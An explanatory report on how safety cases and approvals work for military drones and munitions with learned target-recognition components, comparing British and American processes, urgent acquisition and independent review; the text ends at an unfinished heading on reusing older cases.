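# Safety cases for military systems with learned autonomy that are fielded soon after trials

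## What a safety case is and what a learned component changes

Before a military unit uses a new weapon or vehicle, someone with the authority must accept the risk that it will unintentionally kill or injure people. In the United Kingdom, Australia and some other countries, that person bases the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for ships, aircraft and missiles. The work is now harder because armed forces order drones and robotic vehicles soon after a trial, and because more of these systems contain a learned component, such as a target recogniser, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

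When a unit wants a system that has just done well in trials, somebody has to sign that they understand its risk to life. In September 2026 the US Defense Department announced the winners of Gauntlet II, a competition between small attack drones at Fort Carson in Colorado, and said that each vendor would receive orders from a pool of 60,000 drones. According to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, the Army had by then fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding 30,000 more, and the colonel in charge conceded that training lagged behind. The trials at Fort Carson tested long-range strike and close-quarters attack. Success in such trials belongs in a safety case, but the person who signs also needs to know how the drone could hurt the wrong people and what would prevent it.

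### The argument and its vocabulary

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which sets safety requirements for contractors. The ministry wants the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and to show that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A drone can therefore be shown to be safe enough only for specific conditions, such as daytime attacks on vehicles in open country with no civilians nearby. The approved conditions are the system's operating limits, which engineers of driverless cars call the operational design domain.

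Safety cases developed in civil industry. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, workplace safety before 1974 rested on detailed rules that the authorities wrote for each industry after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set goals and let operators decide how to meet them, and safety cases spread as a way for operators to show that they had done so. They became a legal duty offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue their own part of the case, which works because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft lack such a context, so a single case has to cover their design, upkeep and use.

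People usually read summaries of the safety case rather than the full case. A safety case report summarises the case at one moment, and a command summary draws from it what a commander needs to know. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its project teams, calls for one report before user trials and another before introduction to service. A system that has just finished trials should therefore already have a report, but one written for the trials.

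In these documents, a hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to death or injury when combined with conditions around it. An accident is an event in which somebody is harmed. Severity measures how bad the harm is, likelihood measures how often to expect it, and risk combines the two. Likelihood has two factors, how often the hazard occurs and how often surrounding conditions then turn it into an accident. If a drone strays off course once in 100 flights, and people are underneath on one in 20 of those occasions, the expected rate is 1/100 × 1/20, or one accident in 2,000 flights. Keeping people off a trial range lowers the second factor but does not make the drone more reliable, which is one reason a good trial record can be misleading.

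The Ministry of Defence defines an accident as *unintended* harm, so destroying a lawful target is not an accident. A warhead exploding in its crate is one, and so is an attack on a farm lorry that the software mistook for a rocket launcher. Not every supplier has applied this distinction. *Urgent Operational Requirements* (Cant and Mahony, 2011) describes a safety case for a software-controlled explosive round whose writers claimed that no safety issue remained once the round had left the gun. They had complied with the process, but an independent evaluator would still have to reject the analysis because it left out impacts outside the intended target area.

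In British practice, a risk is acceptable when it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must reduce the highest risks whatever the cost, while good standard practice is sufficient for the lowest. For risks in between, the operator must keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. For example, the operator would have to fit a cheap lock that halves the chance of accidental arming, but not pay for a redesign that costs as much as the whole programme and reduces the risk only slightly. Contractors supply the safety argument, but only an accountable person, called a duty holder in the armed forces, can judge that a risk is ALARP.

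### Three layers

Cant and Mahony, who worked at Australia's defence research organisation, divide a safety case into three layers. Hazard analysis identifies how the system could hurt people. The safety architecture shows how the system's parts combine to prevent that harm. Design assurance gives evidence that each part does its job.

A parked army lorry on a hill shows how hazard analysis, architecture and assurance fit together. Hazard analysis records the lorry rolling as the hazard, and somebody standing below it as the condition that turns the hazard into an accident. In the architecture, the designers include two barriers, a parking brake and wheel chocks, and require that either one alone hold a fully loaded lorry on the steepest permitted slope. Assurance is the brake maker's calculations and tests, which show that the brake meets this requirement. If a unit later parks on a steeper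 slope, the argument no longer applies, even though the brake has not changed.

Weapons complicate a safety case because their dangerous behaviour is also their useful behaviour. Cant and Mahony work through a ship's system that points radar and laser beams at incoming missiles. The beams can injure people, but the system is useless without them. The analysts therefore mark out prohibited areas where friendly people and aircraft stay, and define the hazard as a beam entering one of these areas. Two separate components, a filter on the radar and an interlock, block such beams. Both rely on the ship's information systems to locate the prohibited areas, so the safety case must also cover the quality of that information. For a munition, the equivalent hazard would be an attack outside the approved area or on something outside the approved class of targets.

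In the third layer, the kind of evidence depends on how engineers built the part. The Australian standard that Cant and Mahony use recognises four technologies: analogue hardware, digital hardware, software and human operators. Learned components are not on the list. Because they run as software, the methods for software would apply by default, but those methods do not fit them well.

### How a learned component differs from written software

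To make a target recogniser, engineers collect a large set of images and people label what each one shows. A training program runs the images through a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. The program compares each output with the label and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers check the network on labelled images it did not train on, then freeze the numbers and load them into the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the US Army trains its aided target recognition software on imagery of relevant targets from a range of environments so that it can pick out camouflaged targets in poor conditions. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that developers who work this way supply examples of the objective and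 never define it directly.

Conventional assurance assumes that each requirement can be traced to code that people can read and test. In an invented example, a loitering munition has a learned recogniser that proposes vehicles and an operator who confirms each one, and 60 trial flights have produced no unsafe attack. Its arming software is ordinary written code, and one requirement reads "the warhead must not arm within 200 metres of the launcher". A programmer turns this into a condition in the code. A reviewer can find and read the line, and a tester can try 199, 200 and 201 metres. Because the reviewer can see that the code treats all shorter distances alike, the tester can infer a lot about every other distance from those three results. Each piece of code can also be traced back to the requirement behind it, so reviewers can spot a function that nobody asked for. NASA's reason for tracing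 in both directions is that it helps a team build everything the requirements call for and nothing else.

No line of code corresponds to the requirement "the recogniser must not propose a bus as an armoured vehicle". The behaviour comes from all the network's numbers together, and a reviewer can't tell how it will treat buses by reading them. A recogniser that is correct on two photographs of a bus may still misclassify a third in which the bus has snow on its roof. The problem begins before the code, because nobody can write the detailed requirements that would lead from "recognise armoured vehicles" down to patterns of pixels, which is a large part of the reason for training a network.

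In its standard, the Ministry of Defence calls traceability "fundamental" and warns that losing it can seriously undermine the safety case. But it accepts that a contractor using machine learning might not be able to trace requirements into the software, and asks for "alternative arguments" in that event. Two companion documents are relevant to what those arguments might be: the Ministry's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), which covers software in general, and JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI.

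The gap is only partly new. Human operators are also on the Australian list, and nobody can trace a requirement into a gunner's head. Safety engineers have long managed this through selection, training, drills and supervision. But people who receive a loosely worded goal tend to fill in the missing details sensibly, because they understand the situation. A gunner who has never seen a bus with snow on its roof, for example, still knows that it is a bus. McDermid and colleagues regard the loss of that understanding as the most basic challenge of autonomous systems.

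A learned component also produces errors when nothing has broken. If a brake fails, an engineer can usually find the worn part, but a recogniser that mislabels a lorry may be running exactly as its makers built it. The ministry's standard allows for this by requiring contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions and the unfamiliar failure modes of new technology. McDermid and colleagues conclude that established safety engineering methods still apply to autonomy but need supplementing. They are safety engineers who propose a set of supplementary methods, and their conclusion rests on reasoning rather than tests. It does fit how these systems are built, with learned parts among conventional ones. The road vehicle industry is attempting something similar. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) gives a worked example of an assurance argument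 for a learned object detector in a car.

### Which systems, and which of their parts

A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area before it attacks a target. The United States has spent $6.58 billion on them to date, according to Shephard Media's *August drone digest* (2026). According to an AeroVironment statement reported in Taylor's *Loitering munition systems to be supplied to U.S. Army by AeroVironment* (2026), the Army placed its first order for a new generation of the Switchblade in early 2026, and the larger model includes automatic target recognition. Units also receive simpler one-way attack drones, including more than 1,300 in the US Central Command's region during 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). It is unclear from that total how many contain learned components.

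An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator once activated. This category only partly overlaps the other two. The example munition is not an autonomous weapon because its operator confirms every target, but a software change that removed that step would make it one. Autonomy also does not require learning, since some ship-defence guns follow written rules to fire automatically at fast incoming objects. A drone that a pilot flies by hand, meanwhile, may carry a learned tracker.

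Unmanned ground vehicles run by remote control or on their own software. At Fort Bragg in August 2026, the US Army tried autonomous trucks, obstacle-breaching robots and an anti-drone turret that needed a human's authorisation to engage (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). Most of this technology is still experimental, but the Army has made autonomous combat vehicles and breaching a priority for fielding by fiscal 2028.

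| System | Parts that are often learned | Parts that usually are not |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Target recognition, tracking, some camera-based navigation | Fuzing, flight termination, basic flight control |
| Autonomous weapon | Recognition and tracking of targets | Arming and firing circuits, limits on area and time |
| Unmanned ground vehicle | Detection of people and obstacles, reading of terrain | Emergency stop, brakes, firing circuit of any weapon |

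The table gives the general pattern, and individual products vary. Navigation is the least certain entry. For example, Quantum-Systems (2026) advertises a reconnaissance drone that navigates visually without GPS, which a manufacturer can achieve with learned software, conventional image matching or a mixture. The entries in the right-hand column are more certain. Fuzing arms and detonates the warhead, and flight termination ends a flight that has gone wrong. Engineers can state exactly what each must do, so they would gain little from using training and would lose a great deal of traceability. The conventional methods therefore still cover most parts of the example munition, and the difficulty is in the recogniser and whatever relies on its output.

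A safety case starts from a decision to have the weapon and deals with unintended harm. It does not settle whether autonomous weapons should exist. That debate concerns law, human dignity, accountability and the risk of escalation, and states conduct part of it through the weapons review, the legal check on new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. A weapon's safety case can be sound or poor whether or not people object to the weapon in principle. The separation is not perfect, however. McDermid and colleagues include a process for ethical acceptability in their framework and let it influence what counts as acceptably safe.

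### What it means for a case to stay ahead

The approved argument covers a set *A* of pairs (*v*, *u*), where *v* is the exact version of the system, including the frozen numbers in its learned component, and *u* is the use that a unit makes of it: the place, the weather, the targets, the people nearby and the data link. The case covers the system's actual use as long as every pair that occurs in the field belongs to *A*. If the duty holder approved version 3 of the example munition for daylight use over farmland, the argument does not cover a flight of version 3 over a town. It also does not cover a flight of version 4 over the same farmland, even if version 4 scored better in every test, until somebody extends the argument to it.

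The Ministry of Defence already asks for most of what a safety case for a system with a learned component needs. Contractors must record the exact build of each item they deliver, assess the safety impact of every change, and review the case when a system operates outside its declared limits. They must also allow for functions that are harmless in one environment but hazardous in another. Later changes are easier to manage if a project starts its safety work early. Under *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), the ministry's current policy on equipment safety, teams should assess hazards during concept and early design, when they have the greatest opportunity to build safety in, and should cover maintenance and training as well as operation.

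Learned components make both halves of the pair, the version and the use, harder to keep fixed. Developers can produce new versions quickly, and the US Army is already working with an operational unit on what one of its engineers, according to ExecutiveGov, calls "rapid AiTR adaptation to meet emerging mission demands". Changes in use are harder to see. A unit that moves from farmland into a town changes *u* without changing the munition, so the build record won't show it.

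## Who must approve a system between trial and fielding

British officials use an argued safety case to decide whether to field a system, and the person who buys the system passes the case to the person who will operate it. American officials rely more on a running list of hazards, and more senior officials must accept the more serious risks. Both approaches predate the current wave of learned components, and researchers disagree about how well the British one suits such components.

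### Britain: two people and a handover

Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024), two people share the responsibility. The senior responsible owner (SRO), who runs the programme, is responsible for delivering a system that is "safe to operate". The User, usually someone in the military command that will receive the system, is responsible for keeping it safe to operate and ensuring that it is "operated safely". For the example munition, the SRO would be responsible for arming software that keeps the warhead inert within 200 metres of the launcher. The User would be responsible for training the crews and ensuring that they launch only over the kind of ground the safety case covers.

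Most of the outside control comes early. A standard programme goes through three funding decisions before its main trials, and at each one an approving authority, such as the head office's Investment Approvals Committee, can refuse to pay for the next phase. The second decision needs a safety case report signed by the SRO, and the third needs another, which the User must also endorse. A safety cell at head office reads the evidence and advises the committee, but cannot itself refuse funding. The scope of its advice is unclear, because in one passage the ministry rules out any opinion from the cell on whether the programme's products are safe, while in others it has the cell advise on how confident the committee can be of getting a safe system.

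Once the main trials start, the committee normally has no more decisions to make. The SRO gathers most of the trial evidence during the demonstration phase, but the ministry does not usually require a formal submission at the end of that phase or at the end of manufacture. Therefore, only the SRO, the User and any regulator that has to certify the system can still stop it when it has just done well in trials.

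Approval for a trial is separate from approval for fielding. When the ministry controls a trial, the person accountable for running it must own a separate safety case for that trial only. When a contractor controls the trial and service personnel take part, the ministry must assess the risk to them. When only the contractor's staff take part, the SRO should seek assurance that they are working safely. A company can therefore impress a buyer with a demonstration that produces no safety case owned by the ministry.

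The Ministry of Defence treats the handover at the in-service date as a two-way agreement between the SRO and the User. The SRO must be satisfied that the User understands the remaining risks and has arrangements to manage them. The User must be satisfied that the system is safe to operate, and must sign a new safety case report to accept the case. The SRO must also confirm that the system complies with the law or has an exemption, and that the trial evidence still applies to the version the factory is delivering. This last check is demanding for a learned component. If engineers retrain the example munition's recogniser to correct mistakes seen in its 60 trial flights, the evidence from all 60 flights comes from an earlier version.

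Where an activity needs closer safety management, the User is also a duty holder, with a personal legal responsibility for risk to life among the public as well as their own people. A more senior duty holder must appoint the User to this role before the User takes over the system, and in some cases a regulator must endorse the appointment. After fielding, a commanding officer who needs to use equipment outside its safety case should hold a written dispensation from the chain of command or the duty holder, according to *JSP 815 Element 7*. This would apply, for example, to an officer who wants to use a munition in a town when its safety case covers only farmland.

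The policy gives the least guidance on fast purchases of new technology. In the April 2024 version, the chapter on non-standard acquisition was still marked "to follow". One paragraph on AI and autonomous systems requires the SRO or User to consider their safety assurance actively and to use appropriate models to justify confidence in them, and refers readers to JSP 936 for more. Anything that any programme delivers for use, even an interim version, must still meet the safety requirements in full, with a safety case to support it, unless the SRO has obtained an exemption first.

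### How much risk each person may accept

Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the person who accepts a risk must judge it tolerable, meaning worth taking for what the activity achieves, as well as as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A munition could pass the ALARP test because no practicable improvement remained, and still be too dangerous to use. The ministry accepts that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war, and allows the highest risks only in exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat.

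Staff rate each risk by severity and likelihood, and the rating determines who may tolerate it. A commander or manager can tolerate a medium risk. A high risk may need to be tolerated by the duty holder, where there is one. The most senior leader, the duty holder or a nominated risk owner must formally consider a very high risk, and the activity should stop unless it is essential to a military task. Anyone who finds a risk they lack the authority to tolerate must pass it up the chain of command.

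The September 2026 revision has a separate section on this duty, which is not listed in the contents of the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024). Under the new text, staff must pass a risk upward when they are uncertain whether the existing controls are adequate, as well as when they know the controls fall short. This matters for a learned component because a team may have no evidence that a recogniser is dangerous but still be unable to predict how it will behave in a new place.

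The ministry's recommended matrix measures likelihood as the chance that an event happens within a year across the whole organisation, so the rating depends on how many weapons are launched. Suppose the example munition kills a bystander once in 2,000 launches. If the army launches *n* of them in a year, the chance of at least one such death is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. That is just under 5% for 100 launches, which the ministry classes as very unlikely, 39% for 1,000 (possible) and 78% for 3,000 (very likely). A duty holder who accepted the risk from a small first batch should therefore look at it again when the army orders thousands, even though the risk per launch is the same. The ministry requires the yearly scale only for top-level reporting, so a local team using a different scale could miss the change.

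### The manufacturer's evidence and the regulators

Most of the evidence in the safety case comes from the manufacturer. Defence Standard 00-056 sets out what the manufacturer must supply, once the Ministry of Defence writes the standard into the contract. The main change in Issue 8, from October 2023, was that the ministry replaced "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements to remove commercial ambiguity. Contractors can still agree with the ministry that some clauses do not apply to their product. But the standard still covers products that are commercial, reuse an existing design or are supplied by a foreign government. If the maker followed a different standard, the contractor must show that the evidence is equivalent and make up any shortfall.

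Contractors must keep enough information for somebody else to review and repeat all safety-related design and analysis work, a requirement that is especially hard to meet for learned components. For the munition's arming software, that means keeping the requirements, the code and the test results. The recogniser would also need its training images, their labels and the settings of the training program. The ministry expects large, fast-changing data sets of this kind to cause difficulty and asks contractors to plan for them early. A small company that has trained its recogniser on licensed images may not be free to hand them over.

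On the government side, the signatory is also a named person. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys most British military equipment, issues letters of delegation that set out each holder's safety responsibilities. Where necessary, the letter authorises the holder to give DE&S's final signature on a key document (DE&S, 2025).

Regulators grant the only approvals that the SRO and the User cannot. These regulators are part of the Defence Safety Authority, which is inside the ministry but separate from the activities it regulates. One of them, the Military Aviation Authority, has issued a notice on AI, and others cover ordnance and land systems. A loitering munition flies and carries explosives, so it can fall under more than one regulator, and the SRO has to find out early which certificates it needs. In military aviation, only the case for the complete air system counts as a safety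 case, and suppliers contribute safety assessments to it.

A regulator or certifying body can refuse a certificate or grant a limited one with restrictions on use. The User must agree to the restrictions. If they are temporary, a funded plan to remove them should be in place before the User accepts the system, and the regulator may set a date after which the certificate lapses. An SRO who wants an exemption from a defence safety regulation must ask the regulator responsible. Requests for exemption from legislation usually go to the Secretary of State. Urgency can shorten parts of this process, but it does not allow the SRO to exempt the programme.

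### The American route

The US Defense Department issued its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, in 2012 and amended it in 2023. A programme that follows it keeps a hazard tracking system, a database with an entry for each hazard. The entry records the causes, the initial risk, the measures engineers took, the evidence that those measures work, the remaining risk and the official who accepted it. A programme can also order a report that draws the hazards together, but the standard does not depend on a single argument that the whole system is acceptably safe.

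The standard has four levels of severity and five levels of probability, from frequent to improbable, with a sixth for hazards that engineers have eliminated. The highest severity level, catastrophic, includes any death. A matrix combines severity and probability into a high, serious, medium or low risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's acquisition executive. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must formally agree first.

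The example munition's one death in 2,000 launches leads to a different result here. The standard's suggested figures measure probability over the life of an item, and a munition's operational life is one flight, so the probability is one in 2,000. Under those figures, anything between one in a million and one in a thousand is remote, and a remote catastrophe is a serious risk. If the rate were slightly worse than one in a thousand, the risk would be high and the decision would move up to the acquisition executive. Ordering more munitions would not change the rating. The standard has separate descriptions of probability for a whole fleet, but a team has to choose to use them.

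Because it is hard to estimate how often a software function will fail, the standard classifies software by how much control it has, rather than relying on this matrix alone. In the highest of five software control categories, called autonomous, the software controls hazardous hardware and nobody can intervene in time. In the second, semi-autonomous, an independent safeguard has time to intervene. In the third, redundant fault tolerant, someone or something else must complete the software's command, and there are several independent safeguards. The fourth covers software that only influences decisions, and the fifth covers software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigour, or how much analysis and testing engineers must do.

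An entry for the example munition's recogniser might read "recogniser proposes a civilian lorry as a target", with catastrophic severity. The semi-autonomous category fits the recogniser better than redundant fault tolerant, and gives an index of 1 instead of 2. The team might choose redundant fault tolerant because an operator must confirm the target, but that category needs several independent safeguards. The munition has one operator, who sees the lorry through the same camera the recogniser uses, with the recogniser's suggestion already on the screen.

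At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can analyse the code that runs the neural network, but they learn little from this about how the network will treat lorries. If they can't complete the required work, the standard treats the risk as high, and the programme has to pay for more work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. One strength of the American method is that it records the missing evidence in the database and sends it to someone senior. It is worse at showing a change in the operator's role. If an update removed the operator's confirmation, the recogniser would move to the autonomous category, but its index would still be 1.

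British buyers often consider American equipment, and the Ministry of Defence has set out what a contractor must add when it offers evidence produced under MIL-STD-882E. The contractor must write a command summary and propose separate measures for cyber security, which the American standard does not address directly. It must also identify the British posts that can accept a risk as ALARP and tolerable. Its hazard database can serve as the basis of the British hazard log.

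### Releases for soldiers and reviews for autonomy

The US Army's Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the offices that develop equipment, issues two further documents. Soldiers need a safety release before they handle a new system in a test or in training. It applies to a particular event, at a stated place and time, and lists the hazards and precautions. A safety confirmation comes later and supports the decision to field the system. It states whether the system has met its safety requirements, what hazards remain and what limits the evidence supports. A safety release for testing a drone on a closed range therefore does not allow a unit to take that drone to war, and neither does a British trials safety case.

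Autonomous weapons need a separate review under Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The fielding review involves the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon's design, testing and operator training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

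Many weapons with learned components do not need these officials' approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some defensive systems that operators supervise. The example munition would be exempt as long as its operator chose each target and it had no autonomous mode. Because the semi-autonomous exemption depends on who selects the target, it can cover a munition with a poor recogniser and a hurried operator. The hazard entry and the Army's safety confirmation must then address the risks of that munition.

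| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety record | Argued safety case, summarised in reports | Hazard tracking system |
| Before troops join a trial | Trials safety case, or a risk assessment if a contractor runs the trial | Safety release (Army) |
| Before fielding | Safety case report signed by the User, plus any certificates | Formal risk acceptance and safety confirmation (Army) |
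| Who accepts the highest risks | Most senior leader, duty holder or nominated risk owner | Service acquisition executive, with the users' concurrence |
| Extra step for autonomy | None in JSP 376, which refers to JSP 936 | Senior review under Directive 3000.09, with exemptions |

### How independent the reviewers are

Britain created its Military Aviation Authority in response to the official review of a fatal aircraft accident. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger but was careless work. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to check the work properly. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it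 had flown for so long.

Nominal independent review was clearly not enough, so it matters what each of today's reviewers can see and refuse. An independent safety auditor comes from an outside organisation and examines both the process and the results on the ministry's behalf. Under JSP 376, however, the SRO and User should consider appointing an outside provider where appropriate, and the auditor advises the people who then decide. The regulators are stronger because they can withhold certificates, but they still belong to the ministry, and the Defence Safety Authority reports to the Secretary of State through the ministry's most senior civil servant.

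Small drones may get the weakest outside review. The head office safety cell concentrates on high-risk and complex programmes. When a defence organisation approves a smaller purchase under delegated powers, the Ministry of Defence requires that organisation's head to arrange independent safety advice in proportion to the programme's size, complexity and risk. The organisation that wants the drone therefore arranges the advice on whether to buy it. That is reasonable for a simple camera drone but less reassuring for a cheap armed one with a learned recogniser, because price is no guide to how much harm a mistake could do.

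In the United States, the programme officials who accept most of the risks in the acquisition chain also answer for cost and schedule. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, provides the independent check on major programmes. The director oversees realistic tests of whether weapons are effective and suitable for use, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. A major programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests.

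In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small staff might not be able to provide adequate oversight. The reorganisation went ahead under an acting director.

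The order did not change the office's legal duties, so about half the staff had to carry them out with much less technical help. Its reviews will probably be shallower, although we can't tell from the staff numbers alone how many problems it will miss. The cuts affect small attack drones less directly than aircraft or missiles, because the office mainly oversees major programmes and others that it selects. Many small drone purchases would have fallen outside its work even at full strength, and for those the Army's own testers matter more. The loss is more serious for systems with learned components, because reviewing them takes people who understand how such components fail, and the office relied on contractors for much of its technical expertise.

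### Whether two approvals are enough

Spayne and colleagues (2024), drawing on 20 interviews, argue that the British division between "safe to operate" and "operate safely" does not suit systems with this kind of autonomy. They think the two merge and that such systems need a third approval. McDermid and colleagues would instead keep the existing processes and supplement them.

The example munition shows why the two might merge. With an ordinary missile, the SRO delivers a weapon that flies where the crew aims it, and the User is responsible for crews choosing the right target. A learned recogniser makes part of that choice. Whether it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle depends on how the manufacturer trained it, which is the SRO's concern, and on what the local buses look like, which is the User's. The SRO therefore can't declare the recogniser safe without knowing where units will use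 it. To train crews to compensate for its mistakes, the User has to know when it makes them. If the munition attacks a bus, the SRO and the User can each reasonably blame the other.

The existing rules do address this. The ministry defines a safety case as covering people and procedures as well as equipment, and requires the SRO and User to work together from early in the programme. If it is unclear who is accountable for an action, they must agree who is. The in-service date also depends on both being satisfied at the same time. On this view, the SRO and User of the example munition already have a duty to compare the recogniser's training with the places where units will use it, but lack a good method for doing so.

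The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the current process lacks a responsible person or adequate evidence. If nobody is responsible for whether a learned component suits its surroundings, a third approval would give that job to someone. If the SRO and User both accept the job but can't reliably predict the recogniser's mistakes, a third approver would receive the same inadequate evidence and add a delay. Twenty interviews can show that practitioners find the present division of responsibility confusing, but not that another approval would catch unsafe systems.

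The supplementary approach is practical for a weapon that the forces want soon after its trials, because the SRO and User can adopt better evidence without waiting for the ministry to create a new post. But a programme under pressure may keep the familiar signatures and leave out the supplements, and its safety case report would look much like any other. Spayne's proposal would at least make that omission harder to overlook, provided that the third person had the expertise to judge the evidence and the authority to refuse.

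## What may be shortened when the need is urgent

Ordinary approvals can take months or years, and an army losing soldiers to a new threat may not want to wait. Armed forces therefore keep a faster process, which British officials call an urgent operational requirement, for buying or changing equipment for a current or imminent operation. They use it when an operation exposes a gap that nobody had budgeted for, or when troops need equipment sooner than an existing contract would deliver.

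Britain relied heavily on this route in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cant and Mahony cite a 2009 speech by Andrew Tyler, then chief operating officer of DE&S, who said about 850 of its staff worked on urgent requirements. They had responded to about 1,600 requests and delivered 700 items of new equipment to operations, often in under six months. Tyler thought the route suited existing products that needed only quick modifications. The forces might discard such equipment when the operation ended, so they bought no long-term support for it and did little to integrate it with other systems. A loitering munition is cheap enough to buy this way, but its learned recogniser needs support for as long as units use it, because the targets and their surroundings keep changing.

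### Known and unknown risks

Cant and Mahony ask which risks a force can sensibly take in exchange for speed. A rushed project may fail and leave troops without the equipment, but they are already without it, so a quick attempt is usually better than none. Similar reasoning applies to leaks of secret information, which matter mainly because they could make a mission fail, and the mission is already likely to fail. Costs tend to stay limited because a short project with a fixed budget has little time to overrun. Safety is different because a short schedule does not make a weapon less likely to kill a bystander. Whoever weighs that danger against the needs of the mission has to find out how large it is.

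Their central rule, which follows from this, is that urgency can justify accepting a known safety risk but never an unknown one. Suppose engineers find that the example munition's battery catches fire in one launch in 1,000. A commander who expects an armoured attack can weigh that risk against the danger of having no munitions, and can move the crew back from the launcher. If nobody has asked how the recogniser responds to a bus, the commander has nothing to weigh and no reason to take a precaution.

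A team may have identified a hazard from a learned component without knowing how often it will occur. Part of Cant and Mahony's method helps here, although they do not discuss learned components. After the hazard analysis, a team can set an upper limit on the risk by assuming that the system is of the lowest possible quality. For the munition, the team would assume that the recogniser proposes the wrong vehicle on every flight. If the risk is still acceptable because civilians cannot enter the target area, the commander can use the munition without knowing the recogniser's error rate. Near an open road, the risk under the same assumption would be far too high, and the team would need evidence about the recogniser.

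Australian law required the defence department to take reasonably practicable steps to avert harm, and it made no exception for urgency. Cant and Mahony doubt that a developer who stopped at a worst-case estimate could claim to have taken those steps.

Australia's policy on rapid acquisition was less strict than the two researchers are. Under the rules they describe, the prime minister approved each rapid purchase, officials could not use rapid acquisition to get around existing policy, and somebody still had to certify the equipment as safe. But the government, the chief of the defence force or the head of a service could accept the remaining risk when there was no time for the normal process. Technical regulators could also decide how much regulation to apply in the time available. The Australian Army's version of ALARP was to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable *in that time*.

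Under that wording, a deadline can be a reason to leave out a safety measure. A guard that takes a year to design may be practicable for a peacetime project but not for troops who deploy in a month. But the team must still work out what the guard would protect against, or the official who accepts the risk won't know what it is.

### What a team loses by leaving out a layer

Hazard analysis takes the fewest resources of the three layers of a safety case and is the worst one to drop. Cant and Mahony describe it as a thought experiment by a varied group of people who know how the system could affect the world around it. The group needs a systematic method, but not a finished product or a trial range. Without the group's list of possible accidents, nobody can judge whether the rest of the safety work is sufficient.

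The second layer, the safety architecture, needs a correctness argument, which shows that the system is safe when everything works, and a robustness argument, which shows that it stays safe when a part fails. For the example munition, the correctness argument might show that the munition never attacks a target the operator has rejected, and the robustness argument might show that it breaks off if the data link fails while the operator is deciding. A team in a hurry still needs both, because with only the robustness argument it could show that the design has good backups, but not that the design was safe to begin with. If the team wrote only the correctness argument, it would have shown nothing about failures and would have no grounds for lowering its worst-case estimate of the risk.

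If the team omits design assurance, it has a sound plan but no evidence that the parts can carry it out. For example, the munition's architecture may depend on the recogniser missing very few civilian vehicles in the background of a shot. Unless somebody has measured how many it misses, the team does not know whether the recogniser meets that requirement.

Cant and Mahony conclude that an urgent safety case needs the same body of evidence as a normal one, though they are more flexible about how rigorous each piece of work has to be. They base the required evidence on DEF(AUST)5679, the Australian safety standard they work with. They reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not compare fast projects with slow ones. The reasoning does not depend much on the Australian standard, because each layer of a case uses the results of the one before it, so an early gap weakens everything after it.

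If the schedule shrinks but the evidence required stays the same, more safety work has to be done each month. Suppose the safety work for the munition takes 24 person-months. Two people could finish it in a year, but a three-month programme would need eight. Safety work can also become a larger share of the total effort. If the manufacturer adapts an existing airframe and so cuts the rest of the development from 216 person-months to 36, the share rises from 10% to 40%. A manager who sees that figure may think the safety work has grown out of control, even though it still takes 24 person-months.

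Extra people cannot speed up everything. If the recogniser's developers have no images of the region in winter, they can wait for winter, find somebody else's images or make artificial ones. Otherwise, the munition can be approved for summer only.

### Reusing an older case

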